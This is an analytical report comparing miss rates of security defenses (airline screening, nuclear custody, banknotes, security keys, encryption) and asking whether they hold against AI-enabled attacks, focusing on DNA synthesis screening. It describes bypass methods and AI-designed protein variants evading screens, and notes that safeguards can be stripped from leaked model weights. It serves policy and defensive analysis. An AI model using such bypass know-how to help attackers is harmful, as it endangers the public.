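No theft of a complete nuclear weapon has been confirmed, although GAO's fictitious companies could get licenses for radioactive material. Aircraft hijackers, counterfeiters and code-breakers have also had little success recently against some defenses. A defense can have such a record because it stops the people who try or because hardly anyone tries. Only a defense that stops attackers would hold up if many more people tried.

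Security keys and modern encryption have the best claim to being nearly perfect, because skilled attackers keep trying to break them and mostly have to go around them. Airliners and nuclear weapons have faced far fewer attempts, so their records are weaker evidence.

### Hijackings

There were 305 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today*. In 1973 the American aviation regulator began requiring airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011), hijackings of American aircraft fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, while those of foreign aircraft fell from 30 to 20.

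In addition to screening, a February 1973 agreement committed the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers. Cuba had been the hijackers' most common destination. Hijackings of American aircraft climbed back to 21 in 1980, when some Cuban refugees who wanted to go home carried gasoline aboard, which metal detectors don't pick up.

From 1992 through 2000, nobody hijacked an American airliner, while foreign airliners were hijacked 139 times. By the rule of three, nine years without a hijacking are compatible with a true rate as high as one every three years. Hijackers then took four American airliners on the morning of September 11, 2001. At the time, the rules allowed small knives on board, and airlines trained crews to cooperate because they assumed hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. The nine years without a hijacking were therefore weak evidence of how well the defenses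 would work against hijackers who meant to crash the plane.

Hijackings worldwide have numbered five or fewer a year since 2009, with none in 2015, 2017, 2020 or 2022, according to Recommend's *In 2023 airline hijackings are more fiction than fact* (2023). After the September 11 attacks, airlines reinforced cockpit doors and governments tightened screening. Passengers also became more willing to fight back. A Ripon Society article written about a decade after the attacks observed that a hijacker now risked being beaten to death by desperate passengers. It added that unarmed, mentally disturbed people had tried to hijack American planes since 2001, but terrorists had not.

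The defenses may be part of the reason so few people tried to hijack planes. A terrorist who can't reach the controls, and can't count on frightened passengers staying in their seats, has little to gain from trying. This deterrence is hard to measure because someone who gives up the idea leaves no record.

The cockpit door also helped one attacker. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door. The captain could not break in, and the co-pilot flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

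### Bombs on aircraft

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 998 million commercial jet departures from 1959 to 2025, excluding jets built in the former Soviet Union and China. Boeing's 2002 edition counted 395.8 million through the end of 2001, so about 602 million have taken place since. Among those later flights, a bomb has destroyed one aircraft, a Russian airliner that exploded over the Sinai Peninsula in October 2015, killing 224 people, as Fox News' *Terror in the skies* recounts.

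One loss in 602 million flights is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 127 million, or about one loss every four years at the 2025 level of 33 million departures a year. Fatal accidents are far more common. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025.

These are loss rates, since nearly all of those flights carried no attacker. We need the number of attempted attacks to calculate a miss rate. At least six bombs have got aboard passenger flights since September 2001.

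| Date | How the bomb got aboard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | In a passenger's shoes | He failed to light it, and passengers and crew overpowered him |
| August 2004 (two flights) | With two passengers in Moscow, one of whom boarded after a bribe | 89 dead |
| December 2009 | In a passenger's underwear | It burned the bomber but did not explode |
| October 2015 | ISIS said an airport worker placed it | 224 dead |
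| February 2016 | In a laptop that airport workers in Somalia handed to a passenger | It blew a hole in the plane and killed only the bomber |

The Moscow death toll comes from *Moscow Airliner Bombings*, a page by the training company X-Ray Screener. Both planes were Soviet-built, so Boeing's flight count leaves them out.

Half of the six bombs destroyed an aircraft. The list can't show how often checkpoints work, because it includes only bombs that got past them. Screening may still have helped on the two American-bound flights by forcing the bombers to use small devices without metal parts, which proved unreliable. Other defenses stopped plots earlier. British police arrested the men who planned to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives in 2006, and a tip from Saudi intelligence led officials to the bombs that al-Qaeda hid in printer cartridges in 2010.

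No bomb has destroyed an airliner on a flight to or from the United States since 2001. If each attempt had an even chance of success, four attempts would all fail about 6 percent of the time and five about 3 percent, so the record suggests that there were very few attempts or that each had a much lower chance of success. Airport checkpoints alone can't have lowered the odds that much, given their poor results in the 2015 covert tests.

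Independent evidence suggests that attempts were rare. The Ripon Society article counts 39 attempts to sabotage airliners in the 1980s, 15 in the 1990s and eight in the 2000s. A paper from the Homeland Security and Defense Center counts 75 terrorist attacks on airliners and airports worldwide between September 2001 and the end of 2011, with 157 deaths.

Many attackers avoided the checkpoint. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorist Threats to Commercial Aviation* lists an attempt to shoot down an Israeli airliner in Kenya in 2002, a shooting at a Los Angeles ticket counter the same year, and the 2007 attack on Glasgow airport. Armies have since killed more airline passengers than terrorist bombers have. In 2014, a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine with 298 people aboard. Someone on the ground can also interfere with an aircraft's navigation without going near an airport,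 and IATA says reports of false GPS signals rose 193 percent between 2023 and 2025.

### Nuclear weapons

Eighty years without a confirmed theft of a nuclear weapon are compatible with a true rate of up to one theft every 27 years. If the world's stockpile averaged 25,000 weapons over that time, the record covers 2 million weapon-years and is compatible with up to about one theft per 670,000 weapon-years. At that upper limit, today's stockpile of roughly 12,000 weapons would have a theft about every 56 years.

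The word "confirmed" matters too, because some weapons have been lost or reported missing. In 1997 the Russian general Alexander Lebed claimed that his country could not account for dozens of small, portable nuclear bombs. The Russian government denied it, and nobody has produced evidence that one is in the wrong hands. The United States has lost bombs in accidents. In 1958, a crew dropped one into the sea off Georgia after a collision, and searchers never found it.

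The clean record looks partly lucky, given how serious the documented lapses are. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. An Air Force review in 2008 found that most of the European sites storing American bombs did not meet the Defense Department's security standards. In 2010 peace activists climbed the fence at Kleine Brogel, a Belgian air base where the United States is widely believed to keep some of those bombs, and walked among the aircraft shelters before a guard stopped them.

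Attempts to steal a weapon seem to have been extremely rare. Even if guards had stopped five out of five serious attempts, that record would still be compatible with a miss rate of 45 percent. Outsiders don't know how well the guards would do against a capable force.

The way nuclear weapons are kept should make them hard to steal. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who track nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in 2017 that the weapons were at about 107 sites in 14 countries, few enough to protect with armed guards, vaults and rules that forbid anyone to work on a weapon alone. Many weapons, particularly American ones, also have coded locks, so a stolen bomb would not detonate without the code. Insiders may be the most likely threat. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is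 believed to store nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. There is no evidence that anyone tried to take a bomb.

People who wanted a nuclear weapon have found easier ways to start than stealing one. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took uranium centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Stealing small amounts of nuclear material, as Smirnov did in Podolsk, also seems easier than stealing a weapon.

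### Banknotes

Police, shops and banks withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine ones, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The rate ranged from 51 to 62 per million between 2003 and 2008, peaked at 64 in 2009, and was 18 in 2024, as reported in Delano's *554 000 counterfeit euro banknotes found in 2024* (2025). Russia's central bank found only one counterfeit per million notes in 2025, according to Business Magazine's *One Counterfeit Note for Every Million in Russia, Central Bank Reports* (2026).

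The figure of 14 per million includes only the fakes detected during the year. If a fake circulates for two years on average before anyone detects it, about 28 per million are in circulation at any time. The figure is also not a miss rate, because nobody records the fakes that cashiers refuse, and a fake that nine people accept before a bank's machine catches it is counted only once.

Forgers can't reproduce euro notes' security features well. The European Central Bank says most fakes have no such features or only very poor imitations. Many still get through because people don't check them. Bluewin's *Bundesbank* (2026) reports that criminals in Germany rely mainly on 20- and 50-euro notes, which shops check less closely than larger ones, and that some spend notes marked "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy". Cashiers would catch these marked notes if they read them.

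Banks usually catch the counterfeit notes that cashiers miss, because most notes eventually return to a bank, where machines tested by central banks check them. A fake may pass several times before then, and whoever is holding it when the bank finds it bears the loss. In Germany, about 30,000 counterfeit notes caused losses of 1.75 million euros in the first half of 2026.

It is unclear how much of the low rate reflects a lack of interest from criminals. The European Central Bank's breakdown by denomination implies an average face value of about 51 euros per fake, so the fakes found in 2025 had a total face value of about 23 million euros. Criminals took roughly thirty times as much from British payment cards alone that year. A competent thief has more lucrative options than counterfeiting, and even a forger who makes good copies risks arrest each time they spend a note.

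Counterfeiting levels can also change quickly. Counterfeits in Germany fell 18 percent in a year, but finds of fake 100-euro notes rose 61 percent in six months. Danish authorities recorded more counterfeiting cases in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Rønn, 2026, *Kontanter er populære*). Forgers also make coins, which have fewer security features. Germany found about 64,900 fake coins in the first half of 2026, more than twice the number of fake notes.

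People with enough resources or nerve have overcome the difficulty of printing convincing banknotes. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany used concentration camp prisoners to forge British notes so well that the Bank of England stopped issuing denominations above £5. In 1925, the Portuguese swindler Artur Alves dos Reis used a forged Bank of Portugal contract to get Waterlow, the London firm that printed the genuine notes, to print hundreds of thousands more for him.

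### Security keys

A security key is a small device that proves who is logging in. When a user registers it with a website, the key creates two linked numbers, one public and one secret. The website stores the public number, and the secret one never leaves the device. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, and the key signs both with the secret number. If an employee tries to log in on a fake copy of the company's login page, the signature covers the wrong address, so the real site rejects it. Criminals also can't trick the employee into reading out the secret number, as they can with a password or texted code, because the employee never sees it.

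In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that there had been no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound, the takeover rate over that period could have been as high as one employee in 28,000. Google didn't say how many attacks the keys had stopped, so nobody can calculate the share of attacks that got through.

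A 2019 study by researchers at Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego, measured what share of account hijacking attempts different login checks blocked.

| Extra check at login | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

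Codes sent by text message failed to stop 4 percent of bulk phishing attacks but 24 percent of targeted attacks, because targeted attackers make the effort to ask the victim for the code. Security keys worked at least as well against targeted attacks as against bulk phishing.

A natural experiment followed in the summer of 2022, when one group sent links to fake login pages to the staff of many companies. At least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet services company, received the messages, and three typed in their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare required security keys. Twilio, a communications company, didn't require them, and the same group got into its systems and customer data. The security company Group-IB traced nearly 10,000 stolen logins at more than 130 organizations to the campaign.

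Three failed logins alone are consistent with a miss rate as high as 63 percent, so confidence in the keys comes mostly from how they work. An attacker's chance of guessing a signature is about one in 10^38, so even a billion billion guesses would almost certainly all fail. No test of a checkpoint or a spam filter can support a claim like that, because nobody knows the odds that the next trick will work.

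Security keys do have flaws. In 2024 the French company NinjaLab showed that an attacker could clone a common model by measuring the electromagnetic signals it gives off while signing. The attack took about $11,000 worth of equipment and physical possession of the key, so it doesn't scale to thousands of victims. In 2025 Proofpoint demonstrated a cheaper attack, in which a fake page posed as an outdated browser that couldn't use security keys. Microsoft's login service then offered the victim a weaker method that could be phished. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use this attack.

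Criminals already have other ways in that don't touch the key:

- Once a user has logged in, the website gives the browser a token so that they needn't log in again. In December 2022 malware on an engineer's laptop stole such a token from CircleCI, a software company, and the thief needed no second check.
- A caller can persuade a help desk to register a new device.
- Malware that is already running on a computer can act for the user after a perfectly genuine login.

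### Encryption

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects most of the world's confidential data. The US government adopted it in 2001 after a public competition in which rival teams tried to break one another's designs. Its smallest version has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. The best published general attack, from 2011, takes about a quarter of the work of trying them all. Even with that attack, a machine that could test a billion billion keys a second would need about three trillion years.

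Many people have tried to break encryption. Leaked budget documents put American spending on code-breaking and interception at around $11 billion in 2013. Edward Snowden, who had worked inside that system and leaked many of its secrets, said the same year that well-built encryption could be relied on, but that the National Security Agency could often get around it because the devices at either end were so poorly secured. Encryption's success is therefore harder to explain by a shortage of attackers than that of other defenses. The usual deterrents are also missing, since an attacker with a copy of an encrypted file can keep trying keys indefinitely without being noticed.

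Nobody has proved that AES can't be broken, and both older and newer schemes have been. The previous American standard had a much shorter key, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. In 2022 the Belgian mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru took roughly an hour on one processor core to break SIKE, a candidate standard that had survived about five years of public scrutiny. RSA, a method many systems use to exchange keys and prove identity, would fall to a large enough quantum computer. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with under a million imperfect quantum bits could break a common RSA key in less than a week. His 2019 estimate was for a machine 20 times as large. Standard replacements have existed since 2024, but switching to them won't protect messages that a spy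 has already recorded and could later decrypt with such a machine.

Attackers usually get around strong encryption instead of breaking it. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let anyone read fragments of memory from hundreds of thousands of web servers, sometimes including their secret keys. In 2020 French police put malware on the handsets of EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read messages before the phones encrypted them. The FBI secretly ran a rival network, Anom. Users can also expose their own messages, as American officials did in March 2025 when they planned air strikes in Yemen on Signal, a well-regarded encrypted app, and added the editor of The Atlantic to the group by mistake.

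### Six candidate conditions

Several features recur in these cases. We can test whether each is necessary by looking for strong defenses that lack it, and whether it is sufficient by looking for weak defenses that have it.

| Condition | Strong record without it | High miss rate despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Few assets, or one choke point | Encryption, which protects billions of devices | Airport checkpoints |
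| A check on something the attacker can't copy | Cockpit doors and alert passengers | Plutonium accounts at a large plant |
| High cost or many false alarms accepted | Encryption, which costs almost nothing to use | Drive-through border scanners |
| Failures seen and repaired | Nuclear weapon custody, with almost no attacks to learn from | Card fraud controls |
| Attackers caught when they fail | Security keys | Drug interdiction |
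| Layers that don't share a weakness | AES, a single layer | Drug interdiction |

Every condition has a counterexample on each side, so none is a general rule. Some do much better than others, though.

Guarding about a hundred nuclear sites is clearly easier than guarding every shop till. A single choke point also helps because defenders can check everyone who passes through, but they still have to recognize a weapon. All American airline passengers pass through checkpoints, yet testers got weapons through nearly every time in 2015. Attackers also have a reason to look for a way around a choke point. The Sinai and Somali bombs apparently reached the aircraft with the help of airport workers.

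**Relying on something the attacker can't copy** is the condition that best separates strong defenses from weak ones, at least where attackers keep trying. Security keys, AES and banknotes all meet it, as do chip cards, which have made counterfeit cards a minor problem in Britain. Spam filters, container targeting and airport screeners mostly have to guess from appearances whether something is hostile, and an adaptive adversary can change the appearance.

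The cockpit door is an exception because it keeps everybody out without checking anything, and its record depends partly on how few people have tried to get through it. Where a defense does check for something attackers can't copy, the check must also be precise. Plutonium is about as hard to fake as anything, but plutonium accounting fails at large plants because the measurements aren't precise enough to show that a bomb's worth is missing. Inspectors do far better when the same material sits in separate cans.

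A security feature also has to be checked to be of any use. Cashiers who accept "MovieMoney" could check for a banknote's security features but don't. A security key is stronger partly because the computer checks the web address on every login, however tired or trusting the user is. Email authentication has a different gap, since it confirms where a message came from but not whether the sender is honest.

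**High cost or false alarms.** Americans were spending about $10 billion a year to defend aviation against terrorist attacks, or about $14 per passenger at 2 million passengers a day, according to the Mershon Center's *Mueller, Stewart publish new book on airline security* (2017). It isn't clear that the money went to the measures that work. Stewart and Mueller (2012) note that air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and that their effectiveness is in doubt. They examined cutting that budget to $300 million, spending $44 million on armed pilots, and spending $13.5 million a year to give every American airliner a second barrier that protects the cockpit when its door is open.

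Tolerating false alarms doesn't reliably help either, as the many fruitless searches prompted by the drive-through border scanners suggest. Security keys avoid the trade-off at login, since a genuine key almost always works and a fake one never does. But employees lose keys, and a company can't leave them locked out, so its help desk has to judge which callers are honest. Suppose the help desk gets 100 calls a year from employees who need a new key and 20 from criminals pretending to be employees. If it believes one in five of the criminals' calls, the company has four break-ins a year, however good the keys are.

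Learning of a failure helps only when the defender has a reason to fix it and can do so quickly. Duchesneau (2015) compared a database of attacks with the international aviation rules and found that the rules change in reaction to major attacks. Cryptographers publish attacks on one another's schemes, so users learned that SIKE was broken before it became a standard. Banks see nearly all of their unauthorized card losses but choose to tolerate many of them. TSA took years to deal with nine weaknesses that its own testers had found. Defenders who don't see their failures, as with cocaine in shipping containers, can't begin to fix them.

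A defense can be much more reliable when attackers are caught after failing, because they can't try again. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If 100 attackers each go to prison after one failure, about ten succeed. If they can keep trying, all 100 eventually do. Arrest therefore makes a mediocre defense against hijackers much better than its miss rate suggests. Arrest adds nothing to AES, because even a billion more tries would be hopeless. It does little against drug traffickers, because the courier goes to prison and the organizer sends another. Suicide bombers don't fear arrest after an attack, but arresting them beforehand still stops it.

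**Different kinds of layers.** The Christmas Day bomber of 2009 got past the checkpoint, but his bomb failed and the people around him put out the fire and held him. A trick that beats a body scanner doesn't help against angry passengers. For this reason, airline security as a whole is probably better than its checkpoints alone, as the formula for layers would predict. Drug interdiction also has varied layers, from destroying crops to searching ports, but around 60 percent of the cocaine still gets through because each layer stops too small a share and traffickers can choose routes that avoid some of them.

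### The way around

The strongest checks have mostly led attackers to change methods rather than stop. Chips on bank cards seem to have pushed some thieves toward online purchases. Hijackings nearly disappeared, but the deadliest deliberate attacks on airliners since 2001 have involved missiles, a hidden bomb and a pilot who crashed his own plane. Security keys defeat fake login pages, so criminals try to trick help desk staff instead.

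Bypassing a defense can be difficult. The NinjaLab method requires physical possession of the victim's key, planting a bomb through an airport worker requires finding a corrupt or extremist one, and putting malware on an EncroChat handset took a police force and a court's permission. Each requirement limits how many people can attempt the attack or how many victims one attacker can reach, which helps the defender even when the bypass works. Calling a help desk is easier, since it needs neither special equipment nor an accomplice.

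## Do these failure rates carry over to defenses against AI-enabled attacks?

The simplest ways around a strong defense, such as making a convincing call to a help desk, are also among the easiest for software to repeat thousands of times. That is one reason to expect AI-enabled attackers to do at least as well as card thieves and smugglers have. But the comparison may mislead, because a defender facing a pandemic can't tolerate losses the way banks and customs services can. There is no record of AI-enabled mass attacks to settle the question. The closest current case is screening by companies that make DNA to order, since anyone engineering a dangerous pathogen would almost always need synthetic DNA.

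### Why the rates might carry over

DNA synthesis companies that screen orders check what was ordered and who the customer is. If a company fills a dangerous order without noticing, it records an ordinary sale, so its failures are as hidden as those of a customs officer who misses contraband. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. That could be because screening stopped people or because nobody tried.

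Screeners also have to trade misses against false alarms, as polygraph examiners do. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a 2026 review, cites a test in which an average of 34 percent of a standard search tool's results wrongly flagged a similarity to dangerous sequences. Following up by checking a customer by hand costs about $14, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so companies that check earn a smaller margin than competitors that don't.

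Attackers can also try other DNA providers. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, and not all of them screen orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) points out that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

Automation makes all this worse for the defender. A thousand copies of one worm may count as a single attempt, as Lohn points out, but software can make every copy different. A team led by Microsoft researchers used protein design programs to produce about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, or more than a thousand for each, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

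### Why they might not

Many of the measured failure rates partly reflect how much effort defenders chose to make. One British payment firm cut the rate at which it received scam money by 94 percent once it became liable. A government afraid of a pandemic could presumably force a similar effort. Even so, a 94 percent cut would lower a 3 percent miss rate only to 0.18 percent, 36 times what the 99.995 percent standard allows.

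Some defenders in the record were also guarding against catastrophe. American checkpoints missed 96 percent of test items 14 years after September 11, and the IAEA plans some of its checks on nuclear material with the expectation that they will miss half of all diversions or more. Society should spend more on defense when the stakes are high, but the people who would have to pay may have little at stake themselves. A DNA company that ships a dangerous order will probably never hear of it again, much as banks that received scam money once rarely had to repay it. IFP cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, mostly by preventing pandemics, but none of that gain would go to the DNA companies.

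A better objection is that covert tests measure only one layer of defense, and a plot that gets past an airport checkpoint can still fail at many other steps. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that AI may make information about biology easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and hands-on skill.

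The best evidence on skill is a trial, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work. Access to language models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but novices with the models did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Writers at IFP would bet that no later trial of this kind will find a null result.

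This objection is sound today, but it weakens as AI models improve. Much of aviation's good record comes from how few people try to bomb planes and how hard it is to make a bomb that works. According to the diffusion argument, AI will erode this kind of protection. If it does, the miss rate of the remaining layers will matter much more.

### What tests of DNA screening have found

The Microsoft-led team began testing the screening software around October 2023 and published its results in *Science* two years later. The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. Most vendors then updated their products.

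| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| One tool before the updates | About 23% of altered versions |
| Average across tools after the updates | 72% of altered versions |
| Average across tools after the updates | 97% of the altered versions most likely to work |

The first two figures come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the third comes from an early version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

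The 97 percent figure is more relevant because a protein that no longer works is useless to an attacker. It relies on computer predictions of which versions would work, since the team made none of them. IFP mentions a later laboratory test in which a few harmless proteins, altered in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function, so some of the missed 3 percent would probably not work. But 97 percent is an average across tools, and an attacker would do best against the weakest. Taken at face value, a 3 percent miss rate is 600 times what the 99.995 percent standard allows for 1,000 attempts.

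Researchers found the weakness and told the vendors, most of whom fixed it before the public knew, whereas TSA took years to deal with weaknesses that its own testers had found. In a 2026 retest of four updated tools on a harder task, two did well without any change and the other two improved after further upgrades. But the 97 percent figure, like a spam filter's score, measures performance against past attacks. Horvitz (2026) still warned in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the field urgently needs other approaches. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a Sentinel Bio post, that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without more patches.

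A software score also leaves out companies that don't use the software or ignore its results. In a test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled the testers' orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). That is a 95 percent failure rate, about the same as at the airport checkpoints in 2015. The industry's consortium called the test misleading. IFP acknowledges a heated dispute over method, but says several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening is too weak to stop a determined buyer. Its authors helped with one of those studies and have reviewed evidence from two others. Outsiders can't check the claim, because publishing the details would show attackers where to go. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening.

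IFP gives no compliance percentages for 2026. It reports that a 2024 US framework let companies vouch for their own screening, and that independent tests later found some of them did not screen well enough.

### What refusing an order achieves

IFP aims for more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders by 2030, and for 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those rates multiply, a company picked at random would catch a dangerous order 72 percent of the time and miss it 28 percent of the time. An attacker whose order is refused can try again unless the refusal leads to an arrest.

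Call the chance that an order gets through p, and the chance that a refused attacker is stopped for good r. Each order ends in success, in capture, or in another try, so the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

The table assumes that attackers can't tell which companies screen, that they never give up, and that screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders wherever companies use it.

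| Share of companies that screen | No refused attacker stopped | Half stopped | Nine in ten stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% succeed | 95% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

Refusals alone accomplish nothing against someone who can keep ordering. Most of the protection comes from reporting the customer, which helps far more when most companies screen. Similarly, in a more detailed model that IFP commissioned, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent hardly mattered, but results improved rapidly above 50 or 60 percent.

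IFP also counts on deterrence and cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2 percent of cars there had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. It is doubtful how well this deterrent would transfer, because car thieves want to stay out of prison, while people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not care. But even someone willing to die in an attack has a reason to avoid arrest before it.

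If screening met IFP's targets and nine in ten refused attackers were stopped, 30 percent of determined buyers would still get what they ordered. To meet the 99.995 percent standard, the later steps would have to defeat all but about one in 6,000 of those buyers. IFP doesn't claim that screening would be enough on its own, and also wants controls on live pathogens and contract laboratories. Governments with their own laboratories are a separate problem. Ticong reports that Drew Endy of Stanford thinks the focus on software flaws distracts from secret state weapons programs, which he considers the larger threat.

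### Replies that reject the near-perfect standard

Several critics of strict nonproliferation would rather reduce the number of attacks or the harm they do than look for a near-perfect defense, because either reduction lowers the catch rate a defense needs.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the options by the stage at which they act once a capability has spread. "Avoidance" makes harmful use harder or riskier, for instance through credible punishment, and so lowers the number of attempts. "Defence" stops attempts from causing initial damage, which raises the catch rate society achieves but doesn't change the rate it needs. "Remedy" limits the damage afterwards, for example with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, which lowers the harm per breach and therefore the catch rate society needs.

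Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to search for measures but don't claim that any particular one would work. They also admit that societies adapt slowly. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and some harm from AI might become irreversible before anyone responds.

Toner's alternative is the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a leading company first builds a dangerous capability and when that capability becomes widely available. During the buffer, governments know what is coming and can prepare. Her examples for biology include DNA screening, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or antivirals that work against many pathogens. DNA screening raises the catch rate, and most of the other measures reduce the harm per breach. She also favors modest delays in releasing models, which postpone attempts but don't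 prevent them.

The outcome then depends on how long the buffer lasts. Toner estimates that an AI capability often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a computing cluster to running on a laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and what the public can use at a few months at most. The two estimates measure different things, but neither leaves much time to develop and distribute a vaccine. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine, even though IFP calls that rollout the fastest in history. A government could buy masks in a few months, but it could not develop a new vaccine and deliver it to billions of people in that time. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together.

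Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize resilience most, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Their best evidence comes from computer security, where programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years. Defenders adopted these programs too, and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. They concede that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

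This evidence is strong for cyberattacks and weak for pandemics. Computer worms cost billions of dollars, but companies repaired their machines and carried on. People who are already infected can't be patched the way computers can. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures mostly add layers of defense, so each layer can be less reliable, but they don't make a successful release of a pathogen less deadly.

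| Reply | Number of attempts | Catch rate achieved | Harm per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Lower, through avoidance | Higher, through defence | Lower, through remedy |
| Toner | Postponed | Higher, through screening | Lower (main effect in biology) |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Little change | Higher (main effect) | Lower, mainly for cyberattacks |

Only the first and last columns lower the catch rate that society needs.

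### The case for restricting access, by the same test

People who favor restriction can answer that all three replies are weakest for the most catastrophic attacks. If one release could kill billions and vaccines take years, the only thing that can be changed quickly is the number of people able to try. Restriction reduces that number before any other defense comes into play, and it can help even if it is imperfect. If it kept the capability from 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers, the other defenses would need to catch 99.95 percent of attempts instead of 99.995 percent to keep the overall risk the same.

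Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They think short delays can give defenders time to prepare, and they object only to a lasting regime. Such a regime would need controls on openly released models and perhaps government approval for each new one, and they ask advocates where they would stop. They also note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those rules, and encryption became one of the few defenses that attackers rarely break.

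The nine-out-of-ten example is a poor guide to access controls on AI, because one failure can let in many attackers at once. A checkpoint that misses a gun lets in one gunman, but if thieves publish a model's weights, anyone can get them, including people the controls had stopped. This kind of common-cause failure can happen quickly. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request. They add that small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and that some developers release models without any. Only a handful of AI tools for biological design have safeguards, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

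The number of developers who must all succeed also keeps growing. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later one company claimed to match the model for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. If ten developers reach a dangerous capability and each has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping it secure in any given year, the chance that all ten succeed is 60 percent over one year and 36 percent over two.

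By this standard, restricting AI models does worse than restricting DNA. A DNA company that mistakenly fills an order supplies one customer, and the United States, China and the European Union together are home to about 70 percent of the providers of gene-length DNA. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all reject strict nonproliferation for AI but support screening DNA orders.

How much a delay helps depends on the work people do during it. IFP says two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough DNA screening, although companies want rules. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Scientist by an executive of a DNA provider, calls for national standards and real consequences for companies that ignore them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that researchers and AI companies asked Congress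 earlier in 2026 to make screening mandatory. On November 5, the White House released a national screening policy, but it covers only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress would have to act to cover the rest.
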